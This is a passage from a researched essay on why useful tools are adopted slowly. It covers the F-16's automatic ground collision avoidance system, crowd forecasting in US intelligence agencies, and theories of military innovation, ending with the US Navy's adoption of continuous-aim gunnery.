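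Pilots could also trust the system too much. Three of the 15 pilots said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one had already felt more comfortable flying lower. For this reason, the test pilots disagreed about the arrowheads on the display, which show that a recovery is coming. A pilot could also use them to judge how close to the ground the aircraft can get. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

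These interviews are weak evidence about ordinary squadrons. All 15 pilots had flown the system, most had years of experience with it, and people who helped build something tend to think well of it. But the interviews do show that pilots could accept a machine taking over, which many people had doubted.

### Where the thirty years went

The first version of Auto-GCAS, tested on an experimental F-16, used a radar altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground and covered only a limited range of flight conditions. Engineers added the digital terrain map between 1990 and 1992. But from 1985 to 1997, Auto-GCAS was a support system for other tests on the same aircraft, not a main line of research. The team also spent some of these years helping the Air Force investigate crashes.

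By 1996 the Air Force had no more money for it, so the team looked abroad for partners. Sweden joined, and the nuisance tests followed in 1997. In 1998 the first programme devoted to Auto-GCAS tested a version that worked across the full range of flight conditions. A Pentagon test office and Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, took part in further evaluations in 2000 and 2001. Money for a serious effort to put the system on operational aircraft came only in 2006 and 2007.

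The delay has four possible explanations: pilot resistance, inadequate data storage, lack of money and the lack of a dedicated programme. NLR, drawing on press reports from 2013, emphasises storage. It says the system worked in the 1980s but operational jets could not store enough data for it. Terrain maps are large, so this is plausible for the early years. But the 1980s version also covered too few flight conditions and had no tested standard for nuisance. Even with better storage, the Air Force would not have had a finished tool to adopt until about 1998. Storage is a weaker explanation after that, although NASA was still improving terrain-data compression for the F-22 between 2008 and 2011.

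Resistance from ordinary pilots can't explain much of the delay either, because nobody had offered them the finished system. Pilot culture could still have contributed to the delay by influencing decision-makers. Koltai and colleagues heard the saying that controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak", and found that some decision-makers still believed that good pilots do not crash and so would not need such a system. They also learned that combat systems are often funded before safety systems. An official who shared these views could have delayed Auto-GCAS without rejecting it, by funding something else.

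The thirty years therefore divide into about 14 years of slow, badly funded development, eight or nine years in which a version that had passed full flight tests waited for funding, and seven or eight years of final development and installation. A dedicated programme might have shortened the first period. The middle period looks like the clearest missed opportunity, and low priority explains it better than pilots or storage do. At the 1992–2004 rate, F-16s would have about 21 ground collisions and 15 deaths in eight years. Auto-GCAS would have prevented some of these, but not all, partly because the oldest F-16s could not run it.

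### The accident order and the business case

In May 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to cut accidents by 50 per cent. (Fabara puts the target at 75 per cent, probably because the Pentagon later raised it.) The order did not mention Auto-GCAS, but it made the services answer for their total number of accidents, and ground collisions were one of the largest causes.

In 2005 and 2006, the Defense Safety Oversight Council, a Pentagon body, developed a business case for automatic collision avoidance in fighters. The council found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite the warning systems, and that fighters could reach the accident target only with Auto-GCAS. It then put in $2.5 million to start a programme, becoming the sponsor that Auto-GCAS had lacked.

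By 2012 the Air Force expected the system to save 14 F-16s, 10 lives and $530 million over the remaining life of the fleet, or about $38 million per aircraft. The initial $2.5 million was less than a tenth of the cost of one crash. According to NLR's account, the financial savings finally convinced the Pentagon. Supporters also began presenting the system as an improvement in combat capability as well as safety, because preventing crashes keeps more F-16s available to fight.

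The timing suggests that the order was necessary, though a single case cannot prove it. The flight tests of 1998 and the evaluations of 2000 and 2001 had not led to a funded programme, and the main change afterwards was that senior officials had an accident target to meet. Further test results came after the funding, when the new programme carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries to prepare the system for production.

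### Saves and the spread to other aircraft

Auto-GCAS saved its first pilot in November 2014, two months after installation began. That same month, a former Air Force officer flying an F-16 without it became disoriented and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico, and another pilot died in a similar accident in December. By July 2020, the system had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives a higher count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft on its undated page *Auto GCAS*.

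These counts are better evidence than exists for most preventive tools, because Auto-GCAS activates only when a human could no longer react in time. In most of these cases the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed, and the head-up display can record the event on video. The counts could still overstate the net benefit if some pilots got into trouble because they trusted the system and flew lower. Even so, 10 aircraft in under six years is a lot, given that the Air Force expected to save 14 over the whole remaining life of the F-16.

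Because of this record, the F-35 programme began installing Auto-GCAS in July 2019 instead of in about 2026, as it had planned. In Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019), the general in charge of the programme called the system "long overdue" and estimated that it would prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. The F-22 programme kept the automatic pull-up but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude. This is simpler, but it brings back the problem of using height instead of time.

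Other fleets have moved slowly. Later F-16s need only a software update to run Auto-GCAS, but older ones have analogue flight-control computers, with no software to modify. Taiwan decided in 2019 to add the system to its older F-16s, which first need a partly digital computer. One that did not yet have Auto-GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026, and Taiwan's air force then wrote to the head of the US Air Force to ask for faster work. The Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times* (2026) reports that completion has slipped from 2026 to 2028. In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin installing Auto-GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, twelve years after the Air Force began. In December the Israeli news site Walla (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin would supply the system for Israel's F-16s, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

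A combined version that also prevents mid-air collisions has fared worse. Such collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. The Air Force Research Laboratory showed in 2017 flight tests that the combined system worked. The Pentagon projected that using it on the F-16 and F-35 would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion by 2040. But the aircraft must constantly share their positions, and the data link used in the tests was not suitable for operational use. The laboratory described the lack of a suitable link as the one technical gap that prevented adoption.

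*U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35*, in The Aviationist, describes a mid-air system that American and British engineers were still developing in July 2025. It worked only between military aircraft, because civilian ones do not share a common data link with them. As of late 2026, the combined version does not appear to have entered service on any fighter. It still needs a piece of equipment that lies outside the project before it can enter service. Engineers designed it to leave close-in training undisturbed, and neither false alarms nor pilots' attitudes seem to be delaying it.

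### Drug alerts and light aircraft

Hospital doctors see far more false alarms than fighter pilots do. Prescribing software warns them about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these warnings. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined overridden alerts in outpatient care and judged about half of the overrides appropriate. A doctor who already knows about an interaction and plans to monitor the patient is much like a pilot who already plans to pull up.

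The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 would cause serious harm, and the software flags 99 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 1 per cent of its alerts are then true. If the hospital drops the least useful alerts and the false alarm rate falls to 1 per cent, 9 per cent of the alerts are true and doctors have about a tenth as many to read. The software would probably flag slightly fewer harmful prescriptions, but it could still prevent more harm if doctors started reading the alerts again. A hospital could also copy the 1997 flight tests by asking its doctors which alerts they would want to interrupt them and using their answers to set the threshold.

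Automatic intervention is riskier in a hospital than in a fighter. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that nearly always blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57 per cent of these alerts, compared with about 14 per cent in the control group, which received the ordinary warning. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Auto-GCAS takes over for a few seconds, when the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly crash. Prescribing software is much less reliable at identifying when a patient needs both drugs, so a block can easily break the first Auto-GCAS rule, to do no harm.

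Warnings can also work well in some kinds of flying. Ground-proximity warnings, which regulators require on airliners, have greatly reduced ground collisions, presumably in part because airliners rarely dive at the ground on purpose. An automatic system for light aircraft has trouble avoiding unneeded activations, because its pilots spend so much of their time near runways. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA version tuned for these aircraft. It prevented 98.5 per cent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, about the same as the F-16 system's target. The researchers then ran it on position records from more than 8,000 real flights and found that it would have activated unnecessarily on over 30 per cent of them.

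If one light-aircraft flight in 100,000 were heading for a ground collision, there would be about 30,000 flights with a needless takeover for every crash prevented. Some activations came from errors in the recorded altitudes and might not occur with an aircraft's own instruments. Many others came from ordinary flying near airports, such as practice landings in which the pilot touches down and takes off again, or training for an emergency landing. The 1.5-second limit does not prevent these activations, because a pilot who is landing does not intend to pull up. The software is already designed to switch off near runways, but the researchers concluded that it needs more tuning before it is ready for use.

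## Expert standing and crowd forecasting in US intelligence

Crowd forecasting combines many people's predictions into one probability, without interrupting anyone or taking over their work. It also lets an organisation check later how accurate each person was. Intelligence analysts usually earn their standing through deep knowledge of a country or subject, and few have a record of how often they were right, so a tool that creates one can threaten the people who have to adopt it. Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence agencies paid for two crowd-forecasting tools but barely used either in their reports.

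### How prediction markets and prediction polls work

In a prediction market, people trade options on future events. An option might pay $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date and nothing otherwise. A price of $0.60 implies a probability of about 60 per cent. A trader who thinks the probability is 75 per cent expects to make 15 cents on each option, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up.

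In a prediction poll, each participant states a probability instead of trading. An algorithm then combines the answers, often giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

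Forecasters cannot expect to improve their Brier scores by hedging or exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term depends only on how uncertain she is about the event. The first is zero only if she states what she believes.

### The market and the tournament

In 2010 the office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US agencies, and its research arm IARPA launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. Participants traded points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. But one official estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime.

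The market also lacked a lasting transition partner, an operating office that agrees to take over, fund and maintain a tool once research on it ends. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for all the agencies, took over the market at first but then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate to develop new methods. Funding ran out in 2020.

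From 2010 to 2015 IARPA also paid for the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), a tournament in which five research groups forecast world events by any method they liked. One question was whether Greece would stay in the European Union through 1 June 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited thousands of forecasters, trained them to use base rates and avoid common biases, and put them in teams. Its algorithm gave extra weight to the most accurate forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters.

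According to a 2016 prize essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the project beat IARPA's final accuracy target in its first year, and IARPA cancelled the other groups' contracts after the second. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that the same people tended to do well over time, so the results did not come from a few lucky guesses.

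The agencies circulated the project's training module to analysts, but none of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put the project's forecasts into finished reports. This fits the idea that scoring was an obstacle, because training can make analysts more accurate without recording who was wrong. But a training module is also cheap and needs no permanent office, which could explain the difference just as well.

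### How accurate the market was

Intelligence reports are hard to compare with prediction markets because they seldom give numerical probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted them as questions on a prediction market. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports estimated the probability that each report implied for its forecasts. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), compared with 0.416 for the reports.

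The market had newer information than the reports, but this seems to explain little of the gap. When the readers adjusted their estimates for events since publication, their error fell only to 0.394. The market's lead was also smallest on the questions posted longest after the report, when its advantage in information should have been greatest.

Neither the market nor the reports were very accurate. Of the 15 events the market gave a roughly 60 to 80 per cent chance, only four happened. The study's figures imply that about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who gave every event an 18 per cent chance would have had an average error of 0.30, the same as the market. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, and the market did pick out some events well, since all six it put above 80 per cent happened. But part of its lead over the reports came from giving lower probabilities to events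 that mostly did not happen.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, raised a more serious objection. The five readers had given their own forecasts before opening each report. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188, although each reader had worked alone. After reading the reports, they scored 0.150, slightly better than the market, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their estimates of what a report implied were correlated with their own opinions (0.52), so the study may partly have measured the readers instead of the reports.

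Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, had himself urged agencies to monitor their accuracy. He proposed a cleaner test, in which analysts using their normal methods would answer the same questions as the market's traders. He also pointed out that traders could choose their questions, while analysts usually have to answer the ones they are given.

His objection badly weakens the claim that the crowd was better than individual analysts, but it does less damage to the claim that the market was better than the reports as people read them. Policymakers have to work out what a vague sentence means, and experienced readers often disagreed about it. A numerical probability would have removed that confusion. At least two readers assessed 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their estimates from the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points.

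The best-known claim about the Good Judgment Project, that its top forecasters did about 30 per cent better than analysts who could read secret intelligence, comes from a 2013 newspaper column. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Oliver pointed out that a study often cited for the claim tested the project's wider crowd on 139 questions, not its top forecasters specifically. The agencies therefore had only weak evidence that crowd forecasting beat their own analysts, though they had good evidence that it deserved a proper trial.

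### What 25 officials said

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people between June 2021 and May 2022 about why the agencies had not used these forecasts. Their jobs ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor, and the median interviewee had worked in government for 12 years. The researchers took five possible explanations from earlier studies. They counted an answer towards an explanation if at least one of them initially thought it was relevant and the rest then agreed. On average, each interviewee's answers fitted 1.8 of the five explanations.

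| Explanation | What it means | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts have no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them | 15 (60%) |
| Lack of interest | Decision-makers do not find numerical probabilities useful | 14 (56%) |
| Perceived efficacy | Analysts and policymakers do not know how accurate the forecasts are | 12 (48%) |
| Ease of use | The platforms are too difficult or take too much time | 2 (8%) |
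| Lack of transparency | People distrust a method they cannot follow | 2 (8%) |

The gap between the top three explanations and the bottom two is statistically significant. The order within the top three is not, because with only 25 interviewees, a difference between 15 and 12 could easily be chance.

The researchers mainly asked how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage, so the interviewees suggested remedies, which the researchers then treated as causes. All 25 interviewees already knew about the platforms, and many were contacts from earlier forecasting projects, so the interviews reveal little about analysts who had never heard of the market. All three researchers had published with the leaders of the Good Judgment Project. The figure for transparency is probably also too low, because when the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most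 answers concerned the method behind it.

The 60 per cent figure for bureaucratic politics overstates the evidence that analysts were protecting their standing, because the category covers both fear of being scored and the lack of a responsible office. Some interviewees described a threat to experts. One speculated that middle-ranking officials would be apprehensive because forecasts "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another said that the market challenged the hierarchy by giving analysts' views equal weight whatever their rank. But others complained that no agency was responsible for getting new analytic tools used across the intelligence community. One interviewee who had used neither platform had not felt threatened, because he had assumed that the participants were bored colleagues without a real job.

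Many interviewees thought that one senior sponsor could solve much of the problem. If a high-ranking official asked to see the crowd's forecast, analysts would have a reason to include it, and someone would fund the platform. Auto-GCAS also made little progress towards operational use until it had a sponsor. Sixty per cent of the interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, although some feared that a mandate would lead to box-ticking.

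### Why an analyst may avoid a scored forecast

Friedman and Zeckhauser pointed out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US agencies did not systematically score their own estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) reported in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the agencies resisted scientific measurement and preferred review by colleagues. This choice can be sensible for an individual even if it is bad for the agency.

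Suppose an analyst correctly believes that an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening. If she writes "80 per cent" and it happens, she gets a little credit, worth 1 point to her career. If it does not happen, her managers treat the forecast as a failure, which costs her 6. Her expected payoff is:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4

If she writes that the event is "a serious possibility", nobody can prove her wrong, and her payoff is 0. She is better off being vague, even though nobody could make a better forecast. With these payoffs she should give a number only when she is more than 86 per cent sure, so her agency would get numbers mainly for the events it was most certain about.

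A sponsor can change the analyst's choice. If a senior official wants the number and the analyst loses 2 points by leaving it out, she will include it, because her expected loss from including it is only 0.4. But if she loses 15 points for a wrong forecast instead of 6, that expected loss rises to 2.2 and she will leave the number out again. The penalty may well have grown recently. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances from which US analysts are learning to keep quiet.

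Managers could also remove the problem by judging analysts on many forecasts at once, instead of counting a mistake each time a likely event doesn't happen. If an analyst gives 100 events an 80 per cent chance each, about 20 of them should not happen, and a record like that means her forecasts were accurate.

Thousands of people joined the market voluntarily, so scoring did not put everyone off. They probably enjoyed forecasting, and a bad trade in a points game matters less than a mistake in an official report. Citing the market in a report is riskier for an analyst. If the market's forecast is 40 per cent and hers is 80, she has to explain the disagreement, and everyone can later see which was closer.

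### When an accurate probability does not help

Some intelligence consumers also complained that accurate probabilities did not help them decide anything. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of some outcome is 20 or 40 per cent. Another thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

This complaint holds for some decisions but not others. Suppose an official must decide whether to evacuate an embassy. Evacuation costs $10 million, and an attack on an occupied embassy would cost the equivalent of $100 million. She should evacuate if the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent, so it makes no difference whether it is 20 or 40 per cent. If evacuation costs $30 million, the threshold rises to 30 per cent, and she should stay at 20 per cent but leave at 40. Staying at a true risk of 40 per cent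 would have an expected cost of $40 million, so a forecast that persuaded her to leave would save an expected $10 million.

The choice of questions made the problem worse. Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that questions in the IARPA tournaments were chosen more for being easy to write and score than for their relevance to policy. They recommend that officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions. This should make forecasts more useful, but the questions officials care about most can be the hardest to score. For example, whether an alliance will hold matters more than whether a minister will attend a summit, but only the summit question has a clear answer by a set date.

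Policymakers also want to know why something may happen. The written reports had an advantage here, because the market had no systematic way to summarise its traders' reasons. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers moved their own forecast away from the report's conclusion in 37 cases, and became more accurate in 32 of them. This suggests that they learned something useful from the report's analysis even when its forecast was poor.

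Officials were not wrong to ignore the market's forecasts on questions they did not care about. The agencies are harder to defend because, although accuracy is only a proxy for better decisions, they could have tested whether the forecasts changed any choices. They could have asked a few policymakers for questions that mattered to them and supplied crowd forecasts for a random half of those questions. This would have cost little compared with the tournament.

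### Clinical judgement and aversion to algorithms

Psychologists had met similar resistance decades earlier. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. He found about 20 studies comparing the two, and in all but one the rule did at least as well as the expert. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found that the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent.

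Many clinicians still preferred their own judgement. Grove and Meehl suggested in 1996 that some feared for their jobs or felt the rules threatened their self-image as skilled professionals. These explanations fit the intelligence case well, though they too were largely conjecture.

The prediction market differed from a statistical rule in that it combined the judgements of people, including experts. A statistical rule needs many similar past cases, and there are few for a coup or a nuclear test. Even so, simple rules can be hard to beat in politics. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* mentions a long-term study in which people often struggled to do better than basic statistical models, even in their own fields.

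Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. An analyst with a new secret source may be in the same position. A statistical rule would leave out what she knows, but she could trade on it in a prediction market.

Experiments show that people avoid algorithms in some situations and favour them in others. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that participants became less willing to bet on a statistical model after watching it make some wrong forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a person. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between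 the algorithm and their own judgement, and among people with forecasting expertise.

Together, the two results suggest that analysts will resist a tool like the prediction market, because they are experienced professionals, the market competes with their own judgement, and they can see its mistakes. In an experiment described in fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, forecasters with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore an algorithm's advice, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

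In later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Auto-GCAS similarly lets a pilot pull up harder during a recovery. An agency could let analysts adjust a crowd forecast if they gave a reason, then check whether their adjustments made it more accurate.

### Cosmic Bazaar and the position in 2026

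Britain launched its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the year the American market lost its funding. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the platform's first year. About 200 took part regularly. Forecasters could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that worked with Cosmic Bazaar, put the number of forecasters at 2,000.

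Unlike the US market, Cosmic Bazaar has an office responsible for it. The platform is run by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose post and team are part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers. The platform's early growth shows that officials will take part in a forecasting contest that openly ranks them.

But it is only a partial counterexample, because a platform can be busy without influencing official assessments. British assessments still use terms such as "unlikely" instead of exact percentages, partly so that readers do not take a judgement as more precise than it is, according to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*. A published scale gives the approximate probability each term stands for. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts reached ministers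 or changed an assessment, so there is no British figure to compare with the 10 to 20 American citations.

The National Intelligence Council announced a new pilot in 2022, according to Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, but no public results seem to have followed. The main alternative, INFER, began outside government that year at the University of Maryland, with charitable seed money and in the hope of expanding to classified government sites. It later moved to the research organisation RAND, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* still listed it among RAND's activities in March 2026, but it has since closed. Its archive records 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, slightly more forecasts than the intelligence agencies' own market had collected.

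RAND researchers have continued to argue for the method. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a supplement to analysts' existing techniques. That framing may make it less threatening to experts, but the platform would still need a sponsor and an office to run it.

Lack of familiarity with prediction markets is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2010. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Betting on Democracy* (2026) reports that by October, Americans had staked more than $1.4 billion on prediction markets for the 2026 midterm elections. That popularity has brought a new worry, described in the Project On Government Oversight's *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk*, that commercial markets give people a reason to trade on military information. A classified market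 that uses points instead of money largely avoids this danger, but officials may not make the distinction.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed officials, who most often named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as the best place for a future platform. In October, Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) described that office as losing influence and having tense relations with the CIA and the White House, though its head of analysis was gaining responsibilities. The office would be a natural owner for a new platform, but it may lack the influence to make other agencies use it.

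## How military organisations decide what to adopt

Many of the officials who discussed crowd forecasting thought one senior sponsor could solve much of the problem. Political scientists who study armed forces have argued since the 1980s about who must back a change before a service will make it. They wanted to explain large changes in warfare, such as the arrival of the aircraft carrier, but a small decision tool needs support from many of the same people.

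### Who can make a service change

Barry Posen's 1984 explanation of military change, summarised in Small Wars Journal (2025), is one of the best known. He argues that civilian leaders force change when they fear defeat. They lack the technical knowledge to design it, so they rely on a maverick, an officer who already agrees that change is necessary. Posen's main success story is Britain's air defence before the Second World War, when ministers backed fighters over the air staff's preference for bombers and Hugh Dowding built the system that used them. But Dowding had sat on the Royal Air Force's governing council since 1930, so he fits the role of maverick poorly.

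Stephen Rosen, by contrast, argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that neither civilian leaders nor intelligence about enemies had much influence on major innovations. In his account, peacetime change comes from respected senior officers. They set out a new "theory of victory", an account of how the service will win its next war, and create a promotion path for young officers who take up the new way of fighting.

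Promotion paths matter because armed forces choose their leaders from within. If commanding a battleship is the only route to admiral, an ambitious lieutenant will avoid aircraft however useful they are, and twenty years later nobody on the promotion board will have flown one. Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, worked to make flying a route to high command. Civilians in Congress helped by requiring, from 1926, that carrier commanders be qualified in aviation. *Contemporary American Military Innovation* (Haelig, 2017) describes a more recent example, in which the US Air Force offered incentives to pilots who moved to drones and created two new career fields for drone operations. Such changes are slow because the first officers on a new path need most of a career to reach the top.

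Competition can also push a service to change. When two services want the same mission, each has a reason to develop the new weapon first, as the US Army and Air Force had with missiles in the 1950s. Between the world wars, the US Marine Corps was struggling to survive as a separate service, and it developed new methods of landing troops from the sea. Small Wars Journal describes how its senior officers gave one gifted planner, Earl Ellis, the time and resources to work on these methods. Branches within a service compete too, and Rosen's theory is partly about how a new branch wins.

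Cultural explanations start from what officers take for granted about their work. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, praises Dima Adamsky's comparison of three countries' responses to information technology in warfare. The United States built the new systems, the Soviet Union was the first to recognise that they changed the character of war, and Israel was the first to use them, though only for narrow battlefield purposes. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff write that a service can change when its leaders reshape its culture, when an outside shock forces it to, or when it copies a foreign service. But Griffin notes that most of these researchers do not treat culture as a cause in its own right.

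In a 2006 review, Adam Grissom objected that all of these theories are mainly about the top of the organisation and neglect changes that begin in the field. German gunners in the Spanish Civil War, for example, fired an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun at tanks, a use that their army's own review dismissed in 1937. Later research, surveyed by Griffin, found many improvisations in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they often stayed local. Nina Kollars studied soldiers who built their own gun trucks and found that their informal networks solved the immediate problem without necessarily producing lasting change. Sergio Catignani suggested that good improvisation by British units might even reduce the pressure on the army to learn.

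Ukraine's use of drones shows that change from below can last. *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), written by a Ukrainian colonel and published in Small Wars Journal, reports that small units and volunteers experimented with commercial drones, and that the most effective of them attracted money and official backing. In February 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate military branch. This took about two years of full-scale war, not the decades Rosen's theory would suggest, although senior leaders still had to create the branch.

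### Money and organisational capital

Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the study of crowd forecasting in the intelligence agencies, asked which states can adopt a new way of fighting, regardless of who proposes it. His adoption-capacity theory (2010) has two main variables.

Financial intensity is how much money a state must raise to adopt an innovation. Horowitz judges it by the cost of each unit of hardware and by whether the technology also has civilian uses, which spread the cost of development. Organisational capital is an armed force's ability to change its structure, training and habits. Nobody can observe this directly, so he uses three indicators: how much the force spends on experiments, how broadly it defines its main task, and how old it is. Older forces usually have more offices that can block a change.

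The Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* gives his main examples. Carrier warfare requires a lot of money and organisational change, so most navies looked for ways to counter carriers instead of building them. Nuclear weapons mainly require money. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to take up, and Horowitz uses this to explain why al-Qaeda adopted it and the Provisional IRA did not.

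### Continuous-aim firing

The US Navy's adoption of a new way of aiming guns around 1900 is a useful test of these theories because the change was cheap and its results were easy to count. The classic account is *A Case Study of Innovation* by the historian Morison (1950).

Before 1898, a gun pointer, the sailor who aimed the gun, estimated the range, raised the barrel to match and waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target. He could fire at only one moment in each roll, and because of his reaction time he had to decide to fire before the sights reached the target. Some guns had telescopic sights, but pointers rarely used them because the recoil drove the eyepiece into the eye.

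Percy Scott, a British captain, found a better method that year while watching his gun crews practise in rough weather. One pointer shot better than the rest because he was unconsciously working his elevating wheel to follow the target. Scott changed the gears so that every pointer could raise and lower the barrel quickly enough to stay on target throughout the ship's roll. He put the telescope on a sleeve so that it didn't move with the recoil, and he set up a small moving target for daily practice. The gun, the elevating gear and the telescope had all been on ships for years.

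In 1899 five American ships fired for five minutes each at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice. Six years later, one naval gunner hit a target of 75 by 25 feet at the same range 15 times in a minute, with half the shots inside a 50-inch square. These figures exaggerate the gain, because they compare five ships with one gunner, presumably an exceptional one. Morison puts the overall improvement in the two navies at about 3,000 per cent (roughly thirtyfold) in six years, but gives no source. Target practice is also only a proxy for battle. *Gunnery and Turret Design* (Leary, 1921) reports that later inspections found many ships not entirely ready to fight, and warns that a good score does not prove readiness. But the navy had plenty of room to improve in battle, since only 121 of the roughly 9,500 shots it fired in the Spanish-American War of 1898 were hits, or 1.3 per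 cent.

### Thirteen reports and a letter to the president

William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott in China and tried it on his own ship. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the ship easily outshot every other ship in the Asiatic Fleet at the next target practice. Over two years Sims sent 13 reports to Washington. In them he gave both Scott's results and his own, described the equipment and the training, and explained that most American gears and sights needed changes before the method would work.

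The Bureau of Ordnance, which handled guns and sights, and the Bureau of Navigation, which handled personnel, filed the reports without replying, and cockroaches ate parts of some of them. Sims then sent copies to other officers and sharpened his language so that his papers would be "dangerous documents to leave neglected in the files".

This time the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance answered. He argued that American equipment was as good as British, which was roughly true of standard British equipment but not of the equipment on Scott's ships. He concluded that the fault must lie with the men, whose training was the job of the ships' officers. He also declared continuous-aim firing impossible. In the bureau's experiments, five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not compensate for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

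The bureau had carried out its experiments on solid ground at the Washington Navy Yard, where the crew had to start and stop a heavy barrel whose mass resists any change in its motion. At sea the ship moves while the barrel should keep pointing the same way, so that resistance helps the crew. If the gun is well balanced, they mostly have to overcome friction. Trials often make a tool look better than it is in ordinary use, but these made the method look worse. Scott's ships and some American ones were already using it when the bureau declared it impossible.

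The bureau had some reason to doubt the first reports, because the claims were extraordinary, they came from a junior officer 8,000 miles away, and the navy had just won a war with the old method. But it could have settled the question by altering the guns on just one ship, so the rejection was unjustified and a missed opportunity. The bureau was also a poor judge because Sims was criticising its own equipment. An 1896 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes a telescopic sight that the bureau had designed.

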